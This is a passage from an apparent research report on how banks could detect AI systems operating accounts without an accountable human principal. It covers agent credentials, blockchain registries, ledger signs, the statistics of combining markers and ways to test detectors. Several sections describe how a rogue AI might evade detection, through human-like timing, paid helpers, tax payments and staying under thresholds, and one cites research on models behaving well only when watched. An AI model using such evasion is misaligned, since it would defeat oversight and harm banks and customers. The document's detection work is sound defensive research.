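| Web Bot Auth signature | Whose key signed the request | A thief is using the same agent |
| Visa's signature | Which approved agent made the request | The agent misunderstood its user |
| Mastercard's token | Which card account is paying, and within what limits | Hidden text has misled the agent |
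| AP2 mandate | Which limits the customer's key approved | The customer has forgotten about the agent |
| Proposed delegation records | Which user, agent and session a payment belongs to | The user is a paid helper |

### Registries of agents

Some blockchains have public registries where agents can build a reputation. The main standard, ERC-8004, went live on Ethereum in January 2026 and provides one registry for identities, another for clients' feedback and a third for independent checks of agents' work. Registration doesn't require an identity check, so an identity proves only that someone controls a wallet. Each identity is also a token that its owner can transfer, so a previous owner may have earned its good record.

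*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* examined all 173,473 identities on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered identities | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Valid registration file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
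| Rated agents with feedback only from flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

About 12,000 identities in total, or 7%, declared a service in a valid file. The share in real use is probably lower, because a declared service may have no customers. A wallet that registers thousands of agents does not necessarily run them. For example, one account linked to the Nookplot platform registered 6,975 identities and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses.

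The feedback is even less reliable. An agent's owner can't rate it directly, but can fund a new wallet and rate it from there. A single top rating would lift the typical agent's average above 90 out of 100 and would cost about a quarter of a cent on Base. To find coordinated reviewers, the researchers traced each reviewer's wallet to its first funder and flagged wallets that shared one. This may flag some honest reviewers, because crypto exchanges fund many strangers' wallets, although the largest groups also reused the same scores and tags. Without the flagged reviewers, only about 6,000 identities, or 3.5% of the total, still have feedback, and most of that probably lacks evidence too.

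Independent checks might have helped, but the study found no working validation registry on the three blockchains. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) also left out the validation registry because it held too little data.

Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, counted 386,665 identities on 26 blockchains on 3 August. BNB Smart Chain had 62% of the identities but only 2% of the feedback, so the number of registrations is a poor measure of how much identities are used. Their totals for Ethereum and Base are lower than the May figures, so the two studies probably count identities differently.

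Jin and colleagues also sampled 605 wallets linked to agents that offered tools through MCP, a standard for connecting AI models to other software. Of these, 445 (74%) had sent at least one successful transaction since January. That is far higher than the 7% with a declared service, but only 5% of all identities offered such tools, and one transaction was enough to count. Some of the transactions may also have been the owners' own, because an agent's payment wallet is its owner's wallet unless the owner changes it.

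*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recommends limiting each principal's influence, rather than each wallet's, to make the ratings more reliable. A registry would then need to know which wallets share a principal, which is part of what a bank would hope to learn from it.

### Signs of a person in the ledger

If an account has no useful credentials, the bank can look for signs that a person benefits from the money, such as spending on food and housing, tax payments, and complaints about wrong charges. However, some legitimate accounts show none of these signs, and a paid helper's account may show all of them.

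| Sign | Company | Dormant account | Paid helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Rare, except in businesses such as restaurants | None | The helper's own groceries |
| Rent | Offices or shops | None | The helper's own home |
| Taxes | Yes, if paid from this account | Usually none | Tax on the helper's fee |
| Disputed charges | Raised by staff | None | Possible, on the AI's instructions |
| Replies to the bank | Backed by contracts and invoices | Often none | Plausible, but possibly dictated |

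A missing sign is weak evidence, as it is with paydays and round amounts, because many honest customers use an account only for saving, bills or business. A dormant account provides no evidence either way until it becomes active again. That would be a good time for the bank to ask the holder what changed.

The presence of personal spending can also mislead. Suppose an account receives $60,000 a year. The helper spends $9,000 of it on food and rent, and the other $51,000 goes to servers and investments. The food and rent only show who benefits from the $9,000, so the bank should ask what happens to the rest. An entrepreneur who lives cheaply and reinvests the profits would have the same record for years, until a house purchase or another large personal expense shows who benefits.

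Paying taxes is the most expensive sign to imitate, because the money can't be recovered. A 20% tax on a $60,000 profit is $12,000. An AI might pay it anyway to avoid an investigation, so a tax payment mainly shows that the authorities have a taxpayer on record whom they can question. Disputing a wrong charge costs almost nothing, and an AI that checks every payment would notice the error sooner than most people.

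Replies to the bank's questions are weaker evidence of a responsible person than they once were, because a language model can easily write a plausible letter about a translation business. Mills reports that some banks have tracked AI agents contacting their call centres. A visit to a branch shows that a person exists, but the helper could attend. Facts that outsiders can confirm are more useful, such as a contract with a client the bank can reach. The bank can also ask the holder, without warning, to explain a particular payment. A helper may have to consult someone before answering, but so may an honest owner who leaves the bookkeeping to an accountant.

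### Blocking agents or verifying them

Several large banks have extended the restrictions they announced in October. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reports that JPMorgan now blocks agents from shopping with card details customers have given them. PYMNTS's *RBC Blocks Third-Party Personal AI Agents Over Fraud Risks* (2026) reports that Royal Bank of Canada cited fraud risks when it blocked outside agents from online banking. Ofonagoro's *Six Banks Warn AI Shopping Agents Could Create New Fraud Risks* (2026) describes a similar warning that also covered privacy.

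The banks' best argument is that nobody knows who pays when an agent makes a mistake. In Abbasova's invoice example, the bank could argue that the business authorised the payment, because UK law allows consent in advance. A separate UK scheme reimburses customers whom fraudsters have tricked into paying, but it defines the fraud as deceiving a consumer, and here the fraudster deceived software. The business might therefore not get its money back under either set of rules. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that US lawyers expect disputes over agents to test consumer protection law. Albu adds that regulators have privately welcomed the banks' restrictions, and that Bank of America worries about customers who can't trace money an agent has moved.

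Supporters of verified access argue that agents are coming anyway and that merchants and banks need a way to recognise the honest ones. Visa's *From bot to buyer* points out that agents' purchases often trigger fraud systems built for human customers. Some smaller banks already give agents access to accounts, according to Yang's *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts*. Both sides have money at stake, since Visa earns fees when agents pay by card and the banks want to keep cheap deposits. PYMNTS notes that JPMorgan is building its own cash-moving tool.

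The two sides are closer than this suggests. Most banks allow or plan to allow read-only access, and several executives told Mills that they need a middle ground. PYMNTS's *Plaid Powers Instinct AI Assistant’s Ability to Have Personalized Financial Conversations* (2026) describes an assistant with read-only access. PYMNTS's *Plaid Gives Sierra’s AI Agents Live Access to Bank Accounts* (2026) describes agents that can ask a customer for permission to connect an account during a conversation. JPMorgan's ban on agents in its accounts is due to last until its own protective tools are ready. The remaining disagreement is mostly about when outside agents may move money and what proof they should need.

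The policies affect detection by changing which agents still use the ordinary login. Suppose 1,000 of a bank's customers use agents, and ten rogue AIs also have accounts. If the bank bans agents and half of those customers keep using them secretly, one in 51 undeclared agents is a rogue AI. If it offers a verified channel and 90% of those customers switch to it, one in 11 is. Nobody has published the real proportions, and the advantage shrinks if rogue AIs get into the verified channel through paid helpers. Still, a channel that honest customers want to use would make it easier to find rogue AIs among the remaining agents. Until the rules on liability are settled, a bank could limit the channel to small payments and approved payees.

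### Authority that nobody supervises

A valid credential shows that someone once gave an agent authority, but not that a person still directs the agent or understands what it does. Suppose the owner of an online shop authorises an agent to buy stock, set prices and invest the profits. She reads its weekly summaries for six months, then takes a full-time job and stops reading them. A year later the agent is also selling translations and has invested $40,000 in her name. She passed her identity check, the agent's signature is genuine, and the mandate she gave it hasn't expired.

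It is debatable whether this account still has an accountable principal. The owner is easy to find, and she could probably stop the agent if she looked. But she authorised a shop and may not know the translation business exists. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues list misuse under valid authorisation among the main unsolved problems of agent payments. Such misuse could happen without an intruder or a stolen key.

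Expiry dates reduce the problem. According to Eco, the AP2 specification recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task. If a mandate lasts 30 days, the bank knows that somebody with the customer's key approved it within the last month. Shorter mandates require more approvals, though, and a customer who gets a request every week may approve it without reading it.

A bank could also ask the owner to pause the agent for a day when no wages or bills are due. If the payments continue, the owner has lost control of the account. If they stop, a person may be in control, but a paid helper could also have passed the request to an AI that chose to comply. Even an owner who can switch the agent off may not know what it has been doing.

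## Combining the markers and checking that the detector works

Honest customers' accounts often show one or two of the markers, so a bank should combine several before it acts. The simplest way is to multiply their likelihood ratios. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (2013), a paper about an early medical expert system, explains that this requires the pieces of evidence to be conditionally independent. Within each group of accounts, knowing that one marker is present must not help predict the others.

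Timing markers often fail this condition. Suppose that regular gaps, a flat daily profile and the lack of a silent window each appear in 500 of 1,000 AI-controlled accounts and in 100 of 1,000 human-run accounts. Each marker then has a likelihood ratio of 5. If the three were independent within each group, they would appear together in 125 of the AI-controlled accounts and 1 of the human-run accounts, a ratio of 125. But a scheduler that pays every half hour, day and night, produces all three at once. If every account with any of these markers, in both groups, uses such a scheduler, the second and third markers add no information and the combined ratio is still 5.

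| Assumption | AI-controlled accounts with all three | Comparison accounts with all three | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent markers, compared with people | 125 of 1,000 | 1 of 1,000 | 125 |
| One scheduler causes all three, compared with people | 500 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 | 5 |
| One scheduler causes all three, compared with legitimate automation | 500 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 1 |

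In the earlier example of a bank where 100 of a million accounts are targets, a flagged account would have about a 1 in 81 chance of being a target if the ratio were 125, and about a 1 in 2,000 chance if it were 5.

*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which weighs evidence about whether AI systems are conscious, compares this error to treating two newspapers as independent sources when both took a story from the same wire service. The second newspaper adds a little evidence, but much less than an independent report would. *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (2013) found the same problem in a program for diagnosing lymph node disease. The program wrongly treated related features as independent, so it counted some evidence more than once and its diagnoses were overconfident.

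An analyst with labelled examples can correct for the overlap. *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (2026), a study of how to identify a text's author, uses logistic regression to combine several scores into one ratio:

ln LR = α + β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + β₃s₃

If each of the three markers has a score s of ln 5, or 1.61, and a weight β of 1, the total is 4.83 and the ratio is 125. If the markers always appear together in the labelled data, their weights should add up to 1, which lowers the ratio to 5. A bank could learn such weights to tell automation from people, but it has no labelled accounts for telling a rogue AI from a payroll system. For that comparison, it is safer to use at most one timing marker and to expect it to help only a little.

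### One account in five steps

A bank can avoid much of the double counting by working in stages. Suppose a customer opened an account a year ago for a tutoring business and told the bank to expect $2,500 a month. The account now receives $9,000 a month from about 60 payers. It pays $3,000 to cloud companies, sends most of the rest to a broker, and makes payments at all hours.

1. **Choose the comparison group.** The hours look odd next to those of people who pay by hand. The bank compares the account with other small businesses that sell online, finds that half of them keep similar hours, and stops counting the timing as evidence.
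2. **Remove declared automation.** The customer has declared a savings program that may send up to $6,000 a month to her own brokerage account. The bank checks that the transfers fit this description and sets them aside. About 40 payments a month remain that she initiated or an undeclared program did, mostly small purchases of data.
3. **Score the account against its stated purpose.** Its income is 3.6 times what the customer declared, and few tutors spend a third of their income on servers.
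4. **Link accounts.** Six other accounts at the bank buy from the same small data supplier. One outside account made the first deposit into all seven, and it has funded only nine of the bank's customers.
5. **Seek evidence of a principal.** The bank asks the customer for a contract or tax registration that outsiders can confirm, and for an explanation of one of the data purchases.

She might reply that she and six colleagues sell an AI tutor, and send the company's papers. The bank would then correct the account's stated purpose and ask her to declare the program. Or she might admit that a stranger pays her $300 a month to use the account. The bank would then have found an account without an accountable principal, though it still couldn't tell whether a criminal or an AI was using it.

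The evidence from steps 3 and 4 can overlap too. Suppose honest customers have labelled 95% of the bank's 100,000 automated accounts, leaving 5,000 unlabelled ones alongside 100 rogue AIs. Activity that doesn't fit the stated purpose appears in 40% of the AIs' accounts and 10% of the others, a ratio of 4. A rare shared funder appears in 50% and 5% respectively, a ratio of 10. If the two are independent, an account with both has a 44% chance of belonging to an AI.

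But an entrepreneur who funds several small firms may also forget to update each account's stated purpose. If half of the honest accounts with a shared funder list an outdated purpose, the combined ratio is only 8, and the chance drops to 14%. A 14% chance is a good reason to ask the customer questions but a poor one to freeze the account.

### Why security experts distrust timing

For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) held 14 expert interviews on how outsiders might detect AI systems operating beyond human control. They list 12 observable traces and rate how much each would reveal. Continuous activity at a non-human pace is the only one they rate low, because an AI can easily imitate a human pace.

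Three of the experts assessed timing, and each had a different objection. One said attackers had learned long ago to randomise their timing because defenders looked for regularity. Another expected a rogue AI to work during the day and pause at night. The third thought an agent might have no unusual timing to hide, since without a deadline it could split a large task into ordinary steps that take about as long as a person's.

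Bollinger and colleagues interviewed only three experts, and the fields they list for them do not include banking. The experts were also reasoning about an attack that nobody has confirmed. But most bills can wait until morning, so their objections apply to payments at least as well as to hacking.

All three considered an AI's output more revealing. An AI might do far more work than a task needs, or use the skills of a state intelligence service on a trivial target. A ledger contains little evidence of this because it records what a server cost, not what ran on it.

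The interviewees disagreed about searching for anything unusual. One called it the best available approach to new threats, but a security engineer said of years of such attempts that "we never really succeeded at that". In Project Hertha, models trained on past cases did far better than models that looked for unusual accounts, which supports the engineer's view.

Bollinger and colleagues also call for research on the financial traces AI agents leave, because little exists. They estimate that a very active agent might generate five million tokens (pieces of text) a day, costing about $75. At about $2,250 a month, this would be an unremarkable cloud bill for a small software company. An AI might also take over other people's computers and pay nothing. The researchers therefore want to know which traces each way of getting resources would leave, and who could see them.

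### What it costs to imitate an honest customer

In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) directly measured how hard imitation is. They gave 1,557 people in Kenya an app that recorded how they used their phones, then paid them to change particular habits. Participants found it easier to change how much they contacted others than how much others contacted them. Text messages were easier to manipulate than calls, which cost more, and simple averages were easier to manipulate than complex patterns such as the variability of call lengths.

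Some of this should carry over to payments, because an account's controller decides when money goes out but needs someone else's cooperation, or a second account, to bring money in. The result for complex patterns probably doesn't carry over, because a program can produce variable timing as easily as regular timing.

| What the AI would have to imitate | Main cost |
|---|---|
| Human hours and irregular gaps | Some speed, which matters only for urgent payments |
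| Round amounts | Almost nothing |
| Money that sits idle | Some profit, and more to lose if the bank freezes the account |
| Tax payments | Profit |
| Income from many independent customers | Time and real sales |
| Accounts with nothing in common | Scale, since each needs its own funding, payees and devices |

A marker that is hard to avoid can be useful even if it never exposes anyone, because avoiding it limits what the AI can do. An AI that keeps its accounts fully separate can run fewer of them, and one that waits for real customers grows more slowly. Björkegren and colleagues built a similar idea into their scoring rule, which gives less weight to habits that people can easily change. When they told participants how the scoring worked, standard rules lost 23% of their predictive performance on average, while theirs lost about 8%.

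### Fixed thresholds and secret ones

People can evade a rule with a fixed threshold by staying just below it, for example by depositing $9,500 in cash when banks must report deposits above $10,000. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes safeguards for markets in which many AI agents trade with one another. It argues that if such a market halts trading after a burst of transactions, advanced agents will keep their bursts slightly too small to trigger the halt. It recommends changing the measures over time and hiding them from the agents, as auditors do.

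They did not test this, but the lack of bunching below the Danish bank's secret alert thresholds provides some support.

Secrecy also has costs, however. *Strategic Classification* (2015) notes that fear of gaming is a common reason for keeping such rules secret, particularly in credit scoring. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, examined what happens when people guess at a hidden rule and change their behaviour to fit the guess. They define the price of opacity as

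error when people respond to their guess − error when they respond to the real rule

Keeping the rule secret can add many errors even when people guess it well. People who adjust their behaviour tend to stop as soon as they think they qualify, so many end up close to the boundary, where a small mistake about the rule can change the result. Suppose a bank tolerates undeclared shopping agents as long as each payment is under $500. If it publishes the limit, a careful customer sets her agent's maximum at $450. If it doesn't, she may hear from a friend that $600 is fine and set the maximum there, and the bank flags her.

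Ghalme and colleagues prove that the hidden rule rejects the people whose outcome changes in this way, while the published rule would have accepted them. In their experiments with loan data, secrecy could do the most harm to people with few social connections, who have fewer examples to learn from. Secrecy sometimes makes a rule more accurate, however. The model covers people who want to pass, and many of them deserve to. A bank might accept a greater loss of accuracy if it expected most people near the boundary to be criminals, but that seems unlikely among users of shopping agents.

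A bank could publish what it expects of customers, such as declaring their agents and keeping the account's purpose up to date, but keep its exact cut-offs secret. It should still tell flagged customers which activity it is asking about and let them appeal.

Random reviews would reduce the need for secrecy. If the bank randomly picks 100 of its 5,000 undeclared automated accounts each month, each account has about a 22% chance of being reviewed within a year. An AI with 50 such accounts has a 64% chance of having at least one reviewed in the first month, and staying below a threshold doesn't lower that chance.

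### Testing on synthetic accounts

*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) lists ten common mistakes in applying machine learning to security, including using inaccurate labels, ignoring how rare the target is, and testing only in the lab. Researchers building a detector of rogue AIs risk making all three, because they have no confirmed cases and have to invent some.

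*AMLNet* (Huda, Foo and colleagues, 2025) tests a money-laundering detector on simulated transactions. The simulated Australian customers made 1,090,173 transactions over 195 days, of which 1,745 were laundering. The detector found 97% of the laundering transactions, and 84% of its alarms were correct, for an F1 of 0.90. Without timing features, the F1 dropped to 0.83.

This is evidence that timing helps find launderers who behave as the researchers programmed them to. Huda and colleagues gave customers a preference for business hours and gave laundered money set delays between transfers. They also adjusted the simulation until several measures, including detection rates, matched their targets. Timing was the least realistic part of the data by their own measure, scoring 0.59 out of 1.

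They then retrained the detector on SynthAML, an independent synthetic dataset modelled on Danish banking, and it had an F1 of 0.69 there. Because they retrained it, the result doesn't show whether a detector trained on one bank's data would work at another. They haven't tested it on real bank records.

Synthetic data is more useful for checking that a method works as intended. For instance, a bank could plant 20 invented accounts that share one funder among its real accounts and see whether the linking step finds them.

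### A fraud model that knows about agents

*Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (Ogunsusi, 2026) applied the synthetic approach to AI agents. Its system scores each payment for fraud and checks whether the agent has stayed within its spending limit and permitted tasks. It then approves the payment, rejects it or sends it to a person.

The card purchases came from a public simulation, which *Fraud is Not Just Rarity* (2025) describes as covering 1,000 customers and 800 merchants in 2019 and 2020. Ogunsusi assigned 1,422 invented agents to these purchases and added 12,317 attacks of five kinds. The system caught every payment outside an agent's permitted tasks and every misuse of delegated spending. This result was almost certain, because the system's controls check the same limits that these attacks break.

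Compromised agents, which have valid credentials but have been manipulated or taken over, were harder to detect. The system detected 72.27% of their payments and approved 27.29%. This is the most relevant of the five results because a rogue AI using a customer's genuine credentials would pose a similar problem, although the attacks were simulated.

Features describing customers' past spending raised the average F1 for fraud from 0.52 to 0.67, and the agent features raised it further to 0.69. Most of the gain therefore came from ordinary fraud-detection features. The same type of model had scored 0.79 in an earlier test in the paper, and Ogunsusi does not explain the difference.

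The final policy approved 34.91% of fraudulent payments and stopped 1.03% of legitimate ones. At those rates, about 27% of the stopped payments were fraudulent. The 1.03% false alarm rate is hard to interpret because the simulation contains more attacks than the 7,506 purchases originally labelled as fraud, so some of the apparent false alarms may have been attacks.

Ogunsusi split the data at random for the main comparison of models, so a model could train on a customer's June purchases and be tested on those from May. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) calls this temporal snooping, and it is unrealistic because a bank can learn only from past transactions. The public simulation includes a separate file covering a later period, which could have been used for testing. *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) used that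 file and found that fraud made up 0.39% of the later transactions, compared with 0.57% of those used for training. If Ogunsusi's error rates stayed the same, that drop alone would reduce the share of stopped payments that are fraudulent from 27% to 20%.

The study can't show whether payment records can be used to tell an AI from a person. The agents did not choose any purchases, so the times and amounts still come from simulated human shoppers. Ogunsusi acknowledges that the system needs to be tested on real payments made by agents.

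### Test accounts, new products and reviewed alarms

Banks could produce better data by running agents themselves. Bollinger and colleagues suggest placing autonomous agents in controlled environments to see which signs appear. A bank could open 60 test accounts with its own money. A different employee would run each of the first 20, all using the same shopping agent. A single controller would run another 20 with that agent, and a payroll program would run the last 20. A good linking method should group the controller's accounts together without grouping the employees' accounts.

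Some agents could also have a broad goal, such as increasing the balance, and go unchecked for three months. Their accounts would resemble that of the shop owner who stopped reading her agent's summaries.

If the bank ran 60 such unsupervised accounts and the detector caught them all, the detector could still miss almost 5% of similar accounts. The uncertainty is greater if all 60 use the same product. Test agents may also behave better than agents in actual use. Bollinger and colleagues cite research suggesting that advanced models may follow human values during tests and pursue other goals when unmonitored.

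The bank should also test the detector on agent products that were not in its training data, ideally ones released later. *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (2023) found that detectors trained on one set of Twitter bots often failed on another. Within a single dataset, very simple rules could be highly accurate because they picked up how researchers had collected and labelled the accounts. A bank should therefore try a rule that uses one feature before a complex model. If account age alone separates test accounts from real ones, a complex model's accuracy may only reflect that the bank opened the test accounts recently.

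The bank can estimate how many alarms are wrong by reviewing a random sample. If investigators review 200 alarms and find three accounts without an accountable principal, the true share among all alarms is probably between 0.3% and 4.3%. The investigators need evidence that the detector didn't use, such as contracts and interviews, to avoid the circularity that weakened the x402 labels. The bank should also check whether the false alarms mostly affect particular groups, such as night workers or people who use screen readers.

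Reviews can't show how many rogue AIs the detector misses. Even if it missed all 100 rogue AIs at a bank with a million accounts, a random sample of 1,000 unflagged accounts would have about a 90% chance of containing none of them. For now, the miss rate has to be measured on test accounts.

Real cases may accumulate if investigators record them. One expert told Bollinger and colleagues that corporate security teams don't note whether an attack involved AI, because it makes no difference to stopping it. For every case they close, fraud teams could record whether an agent had access to the account and who had authorised it.
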